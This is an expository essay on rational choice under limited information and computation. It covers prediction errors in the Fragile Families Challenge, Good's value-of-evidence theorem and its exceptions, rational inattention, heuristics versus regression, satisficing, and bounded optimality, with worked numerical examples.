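Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. They focused on grades, for which the best model's R² was 0.19. They chose many children who had done much better or worse than that model predicted, and some whose grades it had predicted well. The main interviewer did not know the child's predicted or actual grades, which made it harder to steer the conversation towards an explanation.

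They found three sources of irreducible error, one of which was events after age 9. A girl they call Bella had a happy childhood, but then her father died, her mother became depressed, and she began to struggle at school. Charles, who attended an online school, spent one term working in the basement, where he played video games. His grade average that term was 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, while the prediction was 3.15. His grades recovered after his mother made him work upstairs again.

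Other causes existed before age 9, but the study had not recorded them. While Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning, and her grandparents gave her an address that let her attend a better school. Her grade average was 3.75, higher than the predicted 3.04.

The study had also recorded some causes too coarsely. At age 9, Hennessey said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers. Her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police, but the model could not distinguish her from children with a much milder version of the same problem. It predicted an average of 2.71, and she reported 1.25.

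These stories are explanations after the fact, and other children may have had similar experiences without their grades changing. The interviews also cannot show how much of the total error each source caused, or how much was irreducible. But they do count against the idea that the survey missed a few crucial questions. Lundberg and colleagues found no small set of extra variables that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions, because what mattered was different for each child.

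Learning error was probably large as well. If an expert cut the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and allowed only simple effects and interactions between pairs, a model would still have 500,500 numbers to estimate from 2,121 families. Data from more families would reduce this error, but it wouldn't show that Bella's father was going to die.

### Which outcomes are easier to predict

In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tested whether the Challenge's six outcomes were unusually hard to predict. They used data from the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. In results from half of the sample, the median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. Compared with a single-variable model, their procedure improved R² by a median of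 only 0.01.

Some outcomes were much easier to predict, especially those that change slowly. R² was 0.63 for whether the child's parents were married to each other, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. A model that used only the child's sex and how tall the child was for their age at 9 predicted height as well as the elaborate procedure. Outcomes that combined several answers were also somewhat easier to predict than single answers (median R² of 0.06 versus 0.02), probably because chance differences between the answers partly cancel.

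Other kinds of records can predict some outcomes better. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used essays by people born in Britain in 1958. Language models predicted the writers' cognitive ability and education from these essays about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments did. This does not show that essays would have improved the Challenge's predictions of evictions or layoffs, which depend much more on what other people do.

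Cantrell and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Sivak and co-authors that compared a small survey with much larger government registers. The survey predicted births and adoptions better, largely because it asked people whether they intended to have children.

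## Is it ever rational to ignore information?

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideal Bayesian who makes a free observation before choosing can expect to do at least as well as one who chooses without it. But real agents can sometimes do better by ignoring information, because taking it in usually requires time or effort, and they often have to learn what it means from only a few examples. In the Fragile Families Challenge, many teams had thousands of variables and still predicted worse than a model that used four.

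### Good's theorem

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts the puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer that Good was answering. Ayer imagined betting on a horse called Eclipse. A bettor can work out the horse's chances given only that the champion jockey will ride it, or given that fact and many others. If a probability is just a logical relation between a claim and some evidence, both answers are correct. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer to base a bet on the second answer.

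Good's answer was that the bettor who uses more evidence has a higher expected gain, or at least an equal one. To see why, let h stand for the possible states of the world, e for the possible results of an observation, and u(a, h) for the utility of act a in state h. The part of an act's expected utility that comes from cases with result e is

V(a, e) = Σ_h P(h and e) × u(a, h)

An agent who doesn't look has to pick one act for all results, so it gets max_a Σ_e V(a, e). An agent who looks can pick the best act for each result and gets Σ_e max_a V(a, e), which is at least as large. It could always pick the act it would have picked without looking, and it switches only when another act is better.

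Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* illustrates this with a $1 bet at even odds on another horse, Red Rum. Suppose a tipster forecasts a win half the time. Red Rum wins 80% of the time when the tipster forecasts a win and 40% of the time otherwise, or 60% of the time overall.

| Forecast | Chance of a win | Contribution if the bettor always bets | Contribution if the bettor follows the tip |
|---|---|---|---|
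| Win | 80% | 30 cents | 30 cents |
| Loss | 40% | −10 cents | 0 |
| Total | 60% | 20 cents | 30 cents |

Without the tip, the bettor should bet, for an expected gain of 20 cents. Listening to the tip raises the expected gain to 30 cents, because the bettor can stay out when the tipster forecasts a loss. Red Rum still wins 40% of the time after such a forecast, so a bettor who listens will sometimes miss a winning bet.

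If the two chances were 65% and 55%, the bettor would bet regardless of what the tipster said, so the tip would be worth nothing. In general, free information has a positive value unless the same act is best for every possible result. A single reading in the workshop was worthless because the operator would leave the machine off either way.

Ayer's puzzle concerned evidence people already have, but the theorem is about gathering new evidence. Good replied that looking something up in one's own records is also an observation, so an agent should keep consulting them as long as this takes almost no time or effort.

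Others had reached the same result earlier. Frank Ramsey proved a version in an unpublished note, and Savage included one in his 1954 book. Torsell adds the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who in 1931 discussed a card lying face down. The chance that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king) is 3/13, but someone who notices a mark on its back and knows that a fifth of marked cards are court cards should use 1/5. She showed that a person who makes repeated bets can expect to gain at least as much with the extra information as without it. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) later extended Good's result to agents who update on evidence they are not certain of.

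### When free information can hurt

Good's proof requires the agent to interpret the observation correctly. Suppose Red Rum's chances are 65% after a forecast of a win and 55% after a forecast of a loss, so the bettor should always bet and can expect to gain 20 cents. A bettor who takes every forecast at face value will not bet when the tipster forecasts a loss, so they will gain only 15 cents on average and would do better to ignore the tipster. Ahmed and Salow cite the economist John Geanakoplos, who traces similar failures to forgetfulness, wishful thinking, stubbornness and lack of imagination.

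Looking must also not affect whatever determines the payoffs. Suppose a friend hides a tossed coin under a cup and offers a bet in which the guesser wins $2 for a correct guess and pays $1 for a wrong one. A guess is worth 50 cents on average. A secret look under the cup would raise that to $2, but if the friend sees the guesser look, the friend will withdraw the offer, leaving the guesser with nothing. A guesser who expects to be caught should therefore not look, even though looking is free. Negotiators and card players face this problem whenever others can find out what they know.

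Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger failure, involving a clock with one hand and no markings. The hand can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59, and an observer who glances at it can tell its position only to within one. If it points at 53, the observer learns only that it points at 52, 53 or 54. Two bets cost 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the number is odd and the other paying $1 if it is even.

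Before looking, the observer should buy neither bet, since each costs 60 cents and is worth 50. Suppose the observer then glances at the hand while it points to 53. Two of the three remaining positions are even, so the "even" bet seems to have a two-thirds chance of winning. The observer buys it and loses. When the hand points to an even number, the observer buys the "odd" bet and loses that instead. The observer therefore always loses 60 cents after looking, even though the glance is free.

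This works only if the observer can't tell exactly which three positions the glance has left open, since anyone who could would know that the hand was at the middle one. Good's proof assumes that an observation reveals which of several mutually exclusive possibilities is true. Here the possible results overlap, because "51, 52 or 53" and "52, 53 or 54" can both be true. Some philosophers deny that a person can have evidence without knowing what it is. Ahmed and Salow leave this dispute open and claim only to show that the theorem depends on it.

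The example also works only if the observer gives each neighbouring position a probability above 25%. Someone who gave 80% to the middle position would buy the winning bet. An observer who knew in advance that the glance was misleading could resolve to buy whichever bet looked worse, and would win every time.

Another exception involves people whose attitude to risk does not fit expected utility theory. Someone draws a ticket at random from 100, and the gambles pay as follows, in millions of dollars:

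| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer A to B, but D to C, because D makes them certain of a million. This is called the Allais paradox, after the economist Maurice Allais. Now suppose they can find out for free, before choosing, whether the ticket's number is above 11. If it is, A and B pay the same, and so do C and D. If it isn't, the choice between A and B is the same as the choice between C and D. A person who would take the chance of 5 million in that case would in effect be choosing C, which they now think worse than D, so they should refuse the information before choosing between C and D. A person who would take the safe million in that case should refuse it before choosing between A and B, because they would in effect be choosing B.

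These preferences violate the axiom that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble never changes which one a person prefers. Defenders of the axiom point out that anyone who violates it might pay a dollar to avoid learning something when they could have had the same gamble for free. Critics reply that hardly anyone is in a position to charge people for not learning something. They also find it odd that, under expected utility theory, people who value extra money less as they get richer and always refuse an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large.

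Ahmed and Salow propose a weaker principle that avoids both counterexamples: an agent should make its act depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so freely. An agent might program a computer to bet on heads if a coin is made of one metal and on tails if it is made of another, without ever learning which metal it is. Since the agent can also program the same bet for both metals, having the option to vary the bet can't make it worse off. Looking first is good advice when it is a way of freely making the act depend on the answer.

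### Searching until it stops being worthwhile

Most information isn't free. In *The Economics of Information* (1961), the economist George Stigler asked how many sellers a buyer should visit to find a low price. Suppose the price of a camera is equally likely to be anything between $100 and $200, and each visit costs the buyer $6 in time and travel. The lowest of n prices is on average 100 + 100/(n + 1) dollars, which is $150 after one visit, $133 after two, $125 after three and $120 after four. The third visit saves about $8 and the fourth only $5, so the buyer should visit three shops and ignore the others.

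A buyer who can decide after each visit whether to continue does better still by taking the first price below about $135. The total cost, including visits, averages about $135, compared with $143 for a buyer who always visits three shops. This strategy is a form of satisficing in which the buyer calculates the acceptable price from the cost of searching.

Stigler's buyer decides how much to search, but each visit yields the same kind of information, an exact price. Someone reading a long contract can also choose what kind of information to get, by skimming all of it, studying one clause, or checking only whether a certain number is above a limit.

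### Rational inattention

The theory of rational inattention studies agents who can choose any kind of information, but for whom processing it takes effort. The economist Christopher Sims started the theory. His *Implications of rational inattention* (2003) models an agent whose actions can depend on its observations only through a channel that carries a limited number of bits. The review *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) uses the internet as an example. People could in principle read any of it, but they choose what to read and stay ignorant of the rest.

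Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, apply the theory to an agent who has to choose one of N acts without knowing their payoffs. The agent starts with probabilities for the payoffs, then chooses what signal to receive about them, and finally picks the act that looks best. It can design the signal in any way it likes, including how often the signal will be wrong in each state. It maximizes

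expected payoff − λ × mutual information between the signal and the state

where λ is the price of information. Sims's original agent had a fixed capacity instead, so it couldn't process more information when more was at stake. An agent that pays by the bit can.

The agent should never distinguish between two signals that lead to the same act, because it would be paying for a difference it doesn't use. It therefore needs only one signal for each act it might choose, and the information it buys equals the mutual information between its act and the state. Matějka and McKay prove that the best strategy chooses act i with probability

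P(i | v) = P(i) e^(v_i/λ) / Σ_j P(j) e^(v_j/λ)

where v_i is the true payoff of act i, v is the list of all the payoffs, and P(i) is how often the agent chooses act i overall. P(i) depends on what the agent believed at the start and on the price of information, but not on the actual payoffs. The agent's choices are therefore partly random. It chooses good acts more often than bad ones, and it favours acts that looked promising from the start.

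An agent chooses between two acts, each suited to one of two equally likely states. The payoff is 1 if the act suits the state and 0 otherwise. The agent has no reason to favour either act, so P(i) is 1/2 for both, and the probability of choosing correctly is e^(1/λ) / (e^(1/λ) + 1). If each nat of information (about 1.44 bits) reduces the net payoff by 0.5, then λ is 0.5 and this probability is e² / (e² + 1), or 88%. The agent acquires about 0.47 bits.

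Comparing what the agent gains and loses by learning slightly more gives the same answer. If the agent is right with probability p, a small increase in p raises its expected payoff by the same amount. Getting the information needed for that increase subtracts λ ln(p/(1 − p)) times that amount, and this multiplier grows as the agent becomes more certain. The agent should stop when the multiplier reaches 1, where its odds of being right are e^(1/λ), or about 7.4 to 1 for λ = 0.5.

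With no information, the agent's expected payoff is 0.50. With a full bit, it would always be right, but its payoff would be 0.65 after the deduction for information. If it gathers only enough information to be right 88% of the time, it is left with 0.72, although it makes an avoidable mistake in about one of every eight choices.

| Price per nat | Chance of choosing correctly | Bits bought |
|---|---|---|
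| 0.25 | 98% | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.47 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 62% | 0.04 |

Doubling the payoffs has the same effect on the agent's choices as halving the price of information, because only the ratio between them matters.

When one state is more likely than the other, the agent is wrong more often in the unlikely one. Suppose the first state has a probability of 80% and the price is still 0.5. The agent now buys only 0.19 bits, and it chooses correctly 98% of the time in the likely state but only 47% in the unlikely one. If the likely state had a probability above 88%, the agent would buy no information and would always choose wrongly in the unlikely state. Maćkowiak and colleagues use the theory to explain why people and governments prepare too little for rare events such as financial crises and pandemics. In the two-state example, neglecting the unlikely state is the best the agent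 can do at this price. But the calculation assumes that a mistake is equally harmful in both states. If mistakes in the unlikely state were much more harmful, the agent would give that state more attention.

The theory also avoids a well-known problem with the standard logit model, which is what its formula reduces to when P(i) is the same for every act. Suppose a traveller takes a bus half the time and a train half the time, and the bus company then adds a second bus that is identical except for its colour. If all three options have the same payoff, the logit model gives each a probability of one third, so the traveller takes a bus two-thirds of the time. A rationally inattentive traveller who knows that the buses are equally fast has no reason to treat the second one as a new option, and chooses between bus and train as before.

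Maćkowiak and colleagues also describe a prediction that agents will often limit themselves to a few actions even when they could choose from a continuous range. A shopkeeper who could set any price might alternate between a regular price and a sale price. Choosing between two prices takes at most one bit of information, which the shopkeeper can use to avoid large mistakes.

### Does attention have a price per bit?

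One argument for using mutual information to measure the effort of getting information is that it is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions an agent would have to ask. If every question takes the same effort, total effort is proportional to the number of bits. But some questions are harder than others. Someone who sees a picture of 100 red and blue dots can tell at a glance whether 10 or 90 are red, but takes much longer to tell 49 from 51. If the two possibilities are equally likely in each case, the answer is one bit in both, and the theory assigns them the same effort and predicts the same accuracy. The main criticism of the measure is that it depends on how probable the states are and not on how similar they look. It also assigns zero effort to working out a remote digit of π, because the digit has only one possible value.

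The model also predicts how accuracy rises with incentives. In the problem with two equally likely states, the odds of being right are e raised to the power of the payoff divided by λ, so doubling the payoff should square the odds. Someone who is right 88% of the time for a payoff of 1 has odds of about 7.4 to 1. For a payoff of 2, the odds should be about 55 to 1, or right 98% of the time. *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy* reports an experiment in which people's mistakes responded less to incentives than the model implies.

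Dean and Neligh also tested the theory in the laboratory in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (2023). Their subjects adjusted their attention when the rewards changed, as the general theory predicts, but the results didn't fit a cost proportional to mutual information. They fit better with a more flexible cost function that allowed a different response to incentives and let some states be harder to tell apart than others, as with the dots.

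Part of this is easy to fix. If each additional bit takes more effort than the one before, perhaps because people get tired, accuracy will respond less to rewards. Matějka and McKay point out that their formula still holds within any one problem, with λ as the effort required for the last bit acquired. Accounting for similarity between states requires a different measure of effort. Caplin, Dean and Leahy's *Rationally Inattentive Behavior* proposes generalizations that also allow for context effects and asymmetries in learning.

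However, a theory that can use any cost function is hard to refute. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that when the agent's initial beliefs are held fixed, rational inattention with a suitable cost function can reproduce any additive random utility model, in which people choose the option with the highest payoff after random noise is added. A good fit to one set of choices is therefore weak evidence that attention is rational. Experiments that change the rewards or the initial probabilities are a better test, and they provide much stronger evidence that people adjust their attention to incentives than that attention has a fixed cost per bit.

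### Why extra information can mislead a learner

An agent can also do better by ignoring information that costs nothing to obtain, if it has to learn from a small sample how that information relates to what it wants to predict. The learning error described by Lundberg and colleagues, the gap between an agent's prediction and the best possible one, has two parts. If f(x) is the agent's prediction in situation x, then

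average of (f(x) − E(Y | x))² = (average of f(x) − E(Y | x))² + variance of f(x)

The averages and the variance are taken over all the samples the agent might have learned from. The first term on the right is the squared bias, which measures how far the predictions are off in a consistent direction. The variance measures how much they change from one sample to another. The total error also includes irreducible error. Statisticians call this breakdown the bias-variance decomposition.

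Suppose a bus is 9 minutes late on an average Monday and 11 minutes late on an average Tuesday, with a standard deviation of 6 minutes on both days. A passenger who doesn't know these averages wants to predict the delay. The passenger could keep a separate average for each weekday, which has no bias and a variance of 36/n after n Mondays and n Tuesdays. Ignoring the weekday and averaging all the records lowers the variance to 18/n, because the average uses twice as many records. But the prediction is then biased by 1 minute, upward on Mondays and downward on Tuesdays, which gives a squared bias of 1.

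With five records for each weekday, separate averages have a learning error of 7.2 and the combined average has an error of 1 + 3.6 = 4.6. The passenger therefore predicts better by ignoring the weekday, even though it makes a difference. The two methods are equally good at 18 records for each weekday, and with more than that the passenger predicts better by taking the weekday into account.

This is consistent with Good's theorem. A Bayesian passenger would start with probabilities for how much the two weekdays might differ, and after five weeks would adjust only slightly for the day. A passenger who keeps separate averages treats every difference in the records as real, which is a milder version of taking a tipster at face value.

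### Fast and frugal heuristics

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that people often predict better by using fewer cues. They study fast and frugal heuristics, which are simple rules that use little information and computation. One of these, take-the-best, is a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure. For example, to judge which of two cities has more people, a person might first ask whether either is a national capital. If exactly one is, the person picks it and stops. Otherwise they go on to the next most reliable cue, such as whether either city has a team in the top football league.

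Take-the-best ranks cues by how often each gives the right answer when it favours one option, then follows the first cue in that ranking that favours one. Later cues can't outvote it, however many there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to lexicographic order, in which the first letter that differs decides which word comes first. Another heuristic, tallying, counts the cues in favour of each option, weighting them all equally. It uses every cue but doesn't require learning how important each one is.

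In *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (1999), Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared both rules with multiple regression, which estimates a weight for every cue. They used 20 sets of real data, on subjects such as house prices and school drop-out rates. Each method learned from half of the cases in a set and then had to make predictions for the other half. These are the average percentages of correct choices:

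| Method | Cues looked up | Cases it learned from | New cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fitted the known cases best but did worst on the new ones, because some of what it had fitted was chance variation in the sample. Take-the-best used less than a third as many cues, and its accuracy fell by only 4 percentage points from known to new cases, compared with 9 for regression. The differences on new cases are small but striking, because many people would expect a method that weighs all the evidence to win easily.

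Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that a rule is good or bad only in relation to an environment, an idea they call ecological rationality. They therefore don't claim that take-the-best is always better. Simon had compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors whose blades are the structure of the task and the agent's ability to compute. Take-the-best suits environments in which one cue is much more informative than the rest. If the right weights for four cues are 8, 4, 2 and 1, each cue outweighs all the later ones combined, so take-the-best makes the same choices as a rule that adds up all the weights. If the cues should have equal weights, tallying is the better rule.

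### Using less of a cue instead of discarding it

The comparison with regression leaves out a third possibility, which is to use every cue but give uncertain ones less weight. In the bus example, the passenger could start from the combined average and adjust for the weekday by only a fraction of the difference in the records. The learning errors are then:

| Records per weekday | Separate averages | Weekday ignored | Best partial adjustment |
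|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.2 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| 18 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 0.72 | 1.36 | 0.62 |

The best adjustment is 22% of the recorded difference when there are five records per weekday, 50% when there are 18, and 74% when there are 50. It is always better than ignoring the weekday or adjusting by the full recorded difference.

In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love concluded that heuristics do well because they contain good assumptions about the environment, and that throwing information away is not an advantage in itself. They built Bayesian models that start with an expectation about the weights of the cues, and varied the strength of that expectation. With a very weak expectation, a model behaves like ordinary regression. With an infinitely strong one, it makes the same choices as tallying or take-the-best, depending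 on what it expects. Models between these extremes predicted best in all their simulations.

This is a strong reply to the claim that ignoring cues improves accuracy. It also agrees with Good's theorem, since a Bayesian with suitable starting beliefs has no reason to refuse a cue that takes no effort to get or use. It is a weaker reply to the other argument for heuristics, that they save effort, because Parpart and her colleagues set aside the effort of looking up cues and combining them. A person who has to work for each cue may reasonably prefer take-the-best, even if a model that uses all the cues would be slightly more accurate. People also need a way to choose the right amount of adjustment. The percentages in the bus example depend on the true difference between Mondays and Tuesdays, which the passenger doesn't know. With very few records, a badly chosen adjustment can do worse than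 ignoring the weekday.

The success of very large statistical models further weakens the argument for simplicity. In *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off*, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues (2019) examined how error on new cases changes with model size in several kinds of model, including neural networks. As a model grew, the error first fell and then rose, reaching a peak when the model was just large enough to fit every training example. This rise matches what textbooks had long taught, that a model with too many adjustable numbers fits the noise in its sample and predicts new cases badly. But when the model grew further, the error fell again, often below its earlier minimum.

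The bias-variance decomposition still holds for these models, because it is a mathematical identity, but variance does not always increase with the number of adjustable parameters. Belkin and his colleagues suggest that a very large model can fit the same data in many ways, and that training tends to find one of the smoother ones. If so, the preference for smooth solutions limits variance, as discarding cues does in take-the-best, and the model can use weak cues without depending too heavily on any of them.

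Learning from little data is still difficult, even with large models. With a sample as small as the one in the Fragile Families Challenge, it is still hard to predict more accurately than a model with a few well-chosen variables.

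## What is a rational choice for an agent that cannot compute the best one?

The camera buyer in Stigler's search problem can take the first acceptable price, but has to work out beforehand which prices are acceptable. Many agents can't do that calculation, or it would take more effort than the savings justify. Theorists who study such agents usually judge an agent's method of choosing as well as its choice. The best-known method is Simon's satisficing, which means taking the first option that meets a set standard.

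### Good enough moves

Simon thought that chess players often choose this way in the middle of a game. Suppose White can recognize some positions as clearly won. White looks for a move that leads to one of them if Black replies in a particular way, and then checks Black's other replies. If those also lead to clearly won positions, White plays the move; otherwise, White tries another.

White never has to rank two good moves. Once White finds a forced win, more searching is pointless because no outcome is better. Simon tried the method on two middle-game positions and estimated that he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each, out of about 10^24 legal ones. But the method works only if players can recognize a fair share of won positions as won. Otherwise they will often fail to find a win.

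Simon's other example is a house seller who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. The seller would presumably prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but Simon argued that offers often arrive one at a time, so a seller who is offered $16,000 has no $25,000 offer to compare it with.

A standard also helps when options are hard to compare. Someone choosing a job can set a minimum for salary, climate and pleasantness without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mixed approach in machine learning, in which engineers maximize a classifier's accuracy and require only that its running time and false alarm rate be acceptable.

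### How high to set the standard

Suppose a seller gets offers one at a time, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Each offer costs 2 to obtain, and the seller can't return to an offer after refusing it. If the standard is r, the next offer exceeds it with probability (100 − r)/100, and by (100 − r)/2 on average when it does. Waiting for one more offer therefore improves on r by an average of

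(100 − r)² / 200

This equals the cost of 2 when r is 80, so the seller should accept the first offer of 80 or more.

| Standard | Average number of offers | Average price | Price minus cost of offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 48 |
| 50 | 2 | 75 | 71 |
| 70 | 3.3 | 85 | 78.3 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 90 | 10 | 95 | 75 |
| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 57.5 |

The best minimum offer to accept equals the amount the seller expects to make by continuing, because refusing an offer makes sense only if the seller expects to do better later. Simon derived the same rule for a house that must be sold by a certain date. If offers are free but only one comes each day, the seller must take anything on the last day, for an average of 50. The day before, the seller should hold out for at least 50, the day before that for 62.5, and the day before that for about 69.5.

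*Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) defines satisficing as a search for an option that meets a standard without optimizing. By that definition, a seller who calculates the figure of 80 is optimizing. The figure is easy to use, but finding it takes nearly complete knowledge of the offers to come. If the offers actually range only from 0 to 60, the best standard is about 44.5, and a seller who insists on 80 will keep paying for offers and never sell.

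Simon's own seller, who doesn't have this knowledge, starts with a high standard and gradually adjusts it as offers come in, until one meets it. More generally, Simon suggested that an agent's standard rises when the agent easily finds satisfactory options and falls when the agent struggles to find them. Suppose the seller starts at 100 and lowers the standard by 5 after each refusal. With offers up to 100, the seller nets about 74 on average, compared with 80 for the best standard. With offers up to 60, the house still sells, but the seller nets only about 24 on average.

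An agent that can't find a satisfactory option can also look for new ones instead of lowering its standard. Simon gave students and friends a business problem in which one option promised either a very large profit or ruin, depending on an event whose probability they couldn't calculate. They were extremely reluctant to stay within the options he offered and tried to invent safer ones. Simon called his principle for adjusting the standard "vague", and it doesn't determine how fast the standard should fall or when the agent should look for new options instead.

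### The cost of thinking

I. J. Good, who proved that free evidence is worth having, pointed out in 1952 that following the rules of rational choice takes time and effort. He later called for "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". On this view, an agent should think harder only if the expected improvement in its choice outweighs the extra time and effort.

Savage's bet on a remote digit of π shows why this is hard to fit into the standard theory. Suppose naming the digit correctly wins $10. A guess has one chance in ten of being right, so it is worth $1. Computing the digit guarantees the $10, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than $9.

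That reasoning assigns a probability of 1/10 to each digit, but the theory's agent is logically omniscient and must give the correct digit a probability of 1. So although weighing the effort of thinking in this way seems sensible, it relies on probabilities that break the theory's rules. In 1967 Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the effort of thinking. He suspected that any attempt would lead to paradox, but he couldn't prove it.

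In 1983 Good suggested imagining an accomplice who knows the digit, so that the bettor can be uncertain about what the accomplice knows without being uncertain about mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that this changes what the bettor is uncertain about. Another approach treats a claim as possible until the agent has shown that it is inconsistent with what the agent knows. Some theorists keep the ideal and measure how far an agent's probabilities depart from it. A method called logical induction revises the probabilities of unproved claims as it computes.

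### Deciding how long to decide

Taking into account the time and effort that thinking takes creates another problem. Suppose a family has to choose a phone contract. They could spend an evening comparing contracts, but first they should decide whether the comparison is worth an evening. That decision also takes time, so they should decide how much time to spend on it, and so on.

*On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems* (Das, 2006) presents the economist John Conlisk's version of this regress. Call the original problem P, and let F(P) be the problem of solving P while taking into account the effort of thinking about it. Solving F(P) also takes effort, so the agent should really solve F(F(P)), then F(F(F(P))), and so on forever. Das reports that researchers almost always stop at F(P) and assume this is good enough.

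Deciding how long to think about a problem often takes less time than the thinking itself. An agent that spends a minute deciding whether to spend an hour loses little, even if the minute was unnecessary. But each level of deliberation won't necessarily take less computation than the one below it. Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that choosing the best computations is often harder than solving the original problem. For example, a chess program needs to know something about where lines of play lead before it can tell which are most worth examining.

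### Choosing a program instead of an act

Russell and Subramanian propose judging the agent's whole program instead of each act or each stretch of thinking. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the program

l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of V(l, M, **E**)

Here M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, and **E** is the set of environments the agent might face, with a probability for each. V is the average utility when M runs program l in those environments. A perfectly rational agent would have to do at least as well as every possible way of responding to observations, including those that no program could carry out in time.

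Bounded optimality changes which chess program counts as best. A program that searches every line to the end would always find the best move, but it would lose on time. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold any one of 2^(2^26) programs. Because that number is finite, at least one of them must have the best average result under tournament conditions. The standard can therefore always be met, though nobody knows which program meets it.

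In a smaller example, a machine has three rules for choosing an act. The quick rule takes 2 seconds and earns a reward of 0.2, the middle one takes 5 seconds and earns 0.5, and the slow one takes 7 seconds and earns 0.7. The machine must act at a deadline that is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. It can run several rules in a row, and at the deadline it follows the best rule it has finished.

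| Program | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Quick rule only | 0.16 |
| Middle rule only | 0.25 |
| Slow rule only | 0.21 |
| Quick, then slow | 0.21 |
| Quick, then middle | 0.25 |

The most accurate rule isn't the best choice, because 70% of the time it doesn't finish before the deadline. If the deadline were known to be 8 seconds away, the best choice would be to run only the slow rule. In general, when the deadline is known, the best program of this kind runs only the most accurate rule that can finish in time.

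Russell and Subramanian also simulated a machine that reads postcodes and sorts letters. Networks that ran longer were more accurate, with 59% correct after one second and 93% after three. Letters arrived at irregular intervals, and if no network had finished when the next letter came, the machine rejected the current one. With an average of six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. Running a fast network early in the sequence reduced the number of rejected letters.

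Limits on computation can also change what is best when agents interact. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If they play a fixed number of rounds and have unlimited computing power, the only equilibrium is for both to defect. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if the players are simple machines whose number of memory states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

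### What bounded optimality leaves open

Bounded optimality stops the regress for the agent, because the agent only has to run its program, not justify it. Someone or something still has to find that program, and Das writes that the burden of rationality has shifted to the designer. He considers this an improvement, since the designer solves the problem once instead of the agent solving it for every decision. But designers are also limited agents, and for any fairly complex task it is very hard for them to build a bounded-optimal program or to prove that they have one.

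The designer must also decide which environments to expect and how likely each one is. A program that is optimal for the wrong expectations may do badly. Das gives the example of Mary, who must make 100 yes-or-no predictions and learns the right answer after each. Many learning methods could help her, and none is clearly best across all domains. He suggests designers use the best program known, test it on realistic problems, and ask whether they would let the program make such decisions for them.

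For an agent with many tasks, the best program overall may not be the best for any single task, because time and memory used on one are unavailable for the others. An agent that learns may have no single best program to settle on. Russell and Subramanian suggest that if its program is small, the program may have to keep rewriting itself as it becomes obsolete.

Asymptotic bounded optimality is a weaker standard that is easier to meet. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine. One such program needs no information about when the deadline will come. It runs the best method for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, and so on.

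Suppose the deadline comes after t seconds. The first method in the series designed for t seconds or more takes less than 2t seconds, and all the runs up to and including it take less than 4t. On a machine four times as fast, the agent therefore has an answer at least as good as it would have had by preparing for that deadline on the original machine. Without a deadline, the agent still needs to know when to stop thinking. Russell and Subramanian have the designer set a target for the quality of the answer. They call this target an "aspiration level", the term Simon used for his standard.

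### Is one more computation worthwhile?

A program can control its own thinking by estimating the value of each further computation. This is called metareasoning. The value of a computation is

expected utility of the act chosen after it − expected utility of the act that looks best now − cost of the time it takes

Suppose a delivery firm estimates that one route will save 10 minutes and another 8. It could analyse the second route in more detail, which would change that route's estimate to either 14 or 2 minutes, with equal probability. If the new estimate is 14, the firm switches and gains 4 minutes. If it is 2, the firm keeps the first route and gains nothing. The analysis therefore gains 2 minutes on average. If it delays the driver by half a minute, the net gain is 1.5 minutes, but if it delays the driver by 3 minutes, the firm should skip it.

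If the new estimate would be either 9 or 7, the analysis would be worthless, like any information that can't change a choice.

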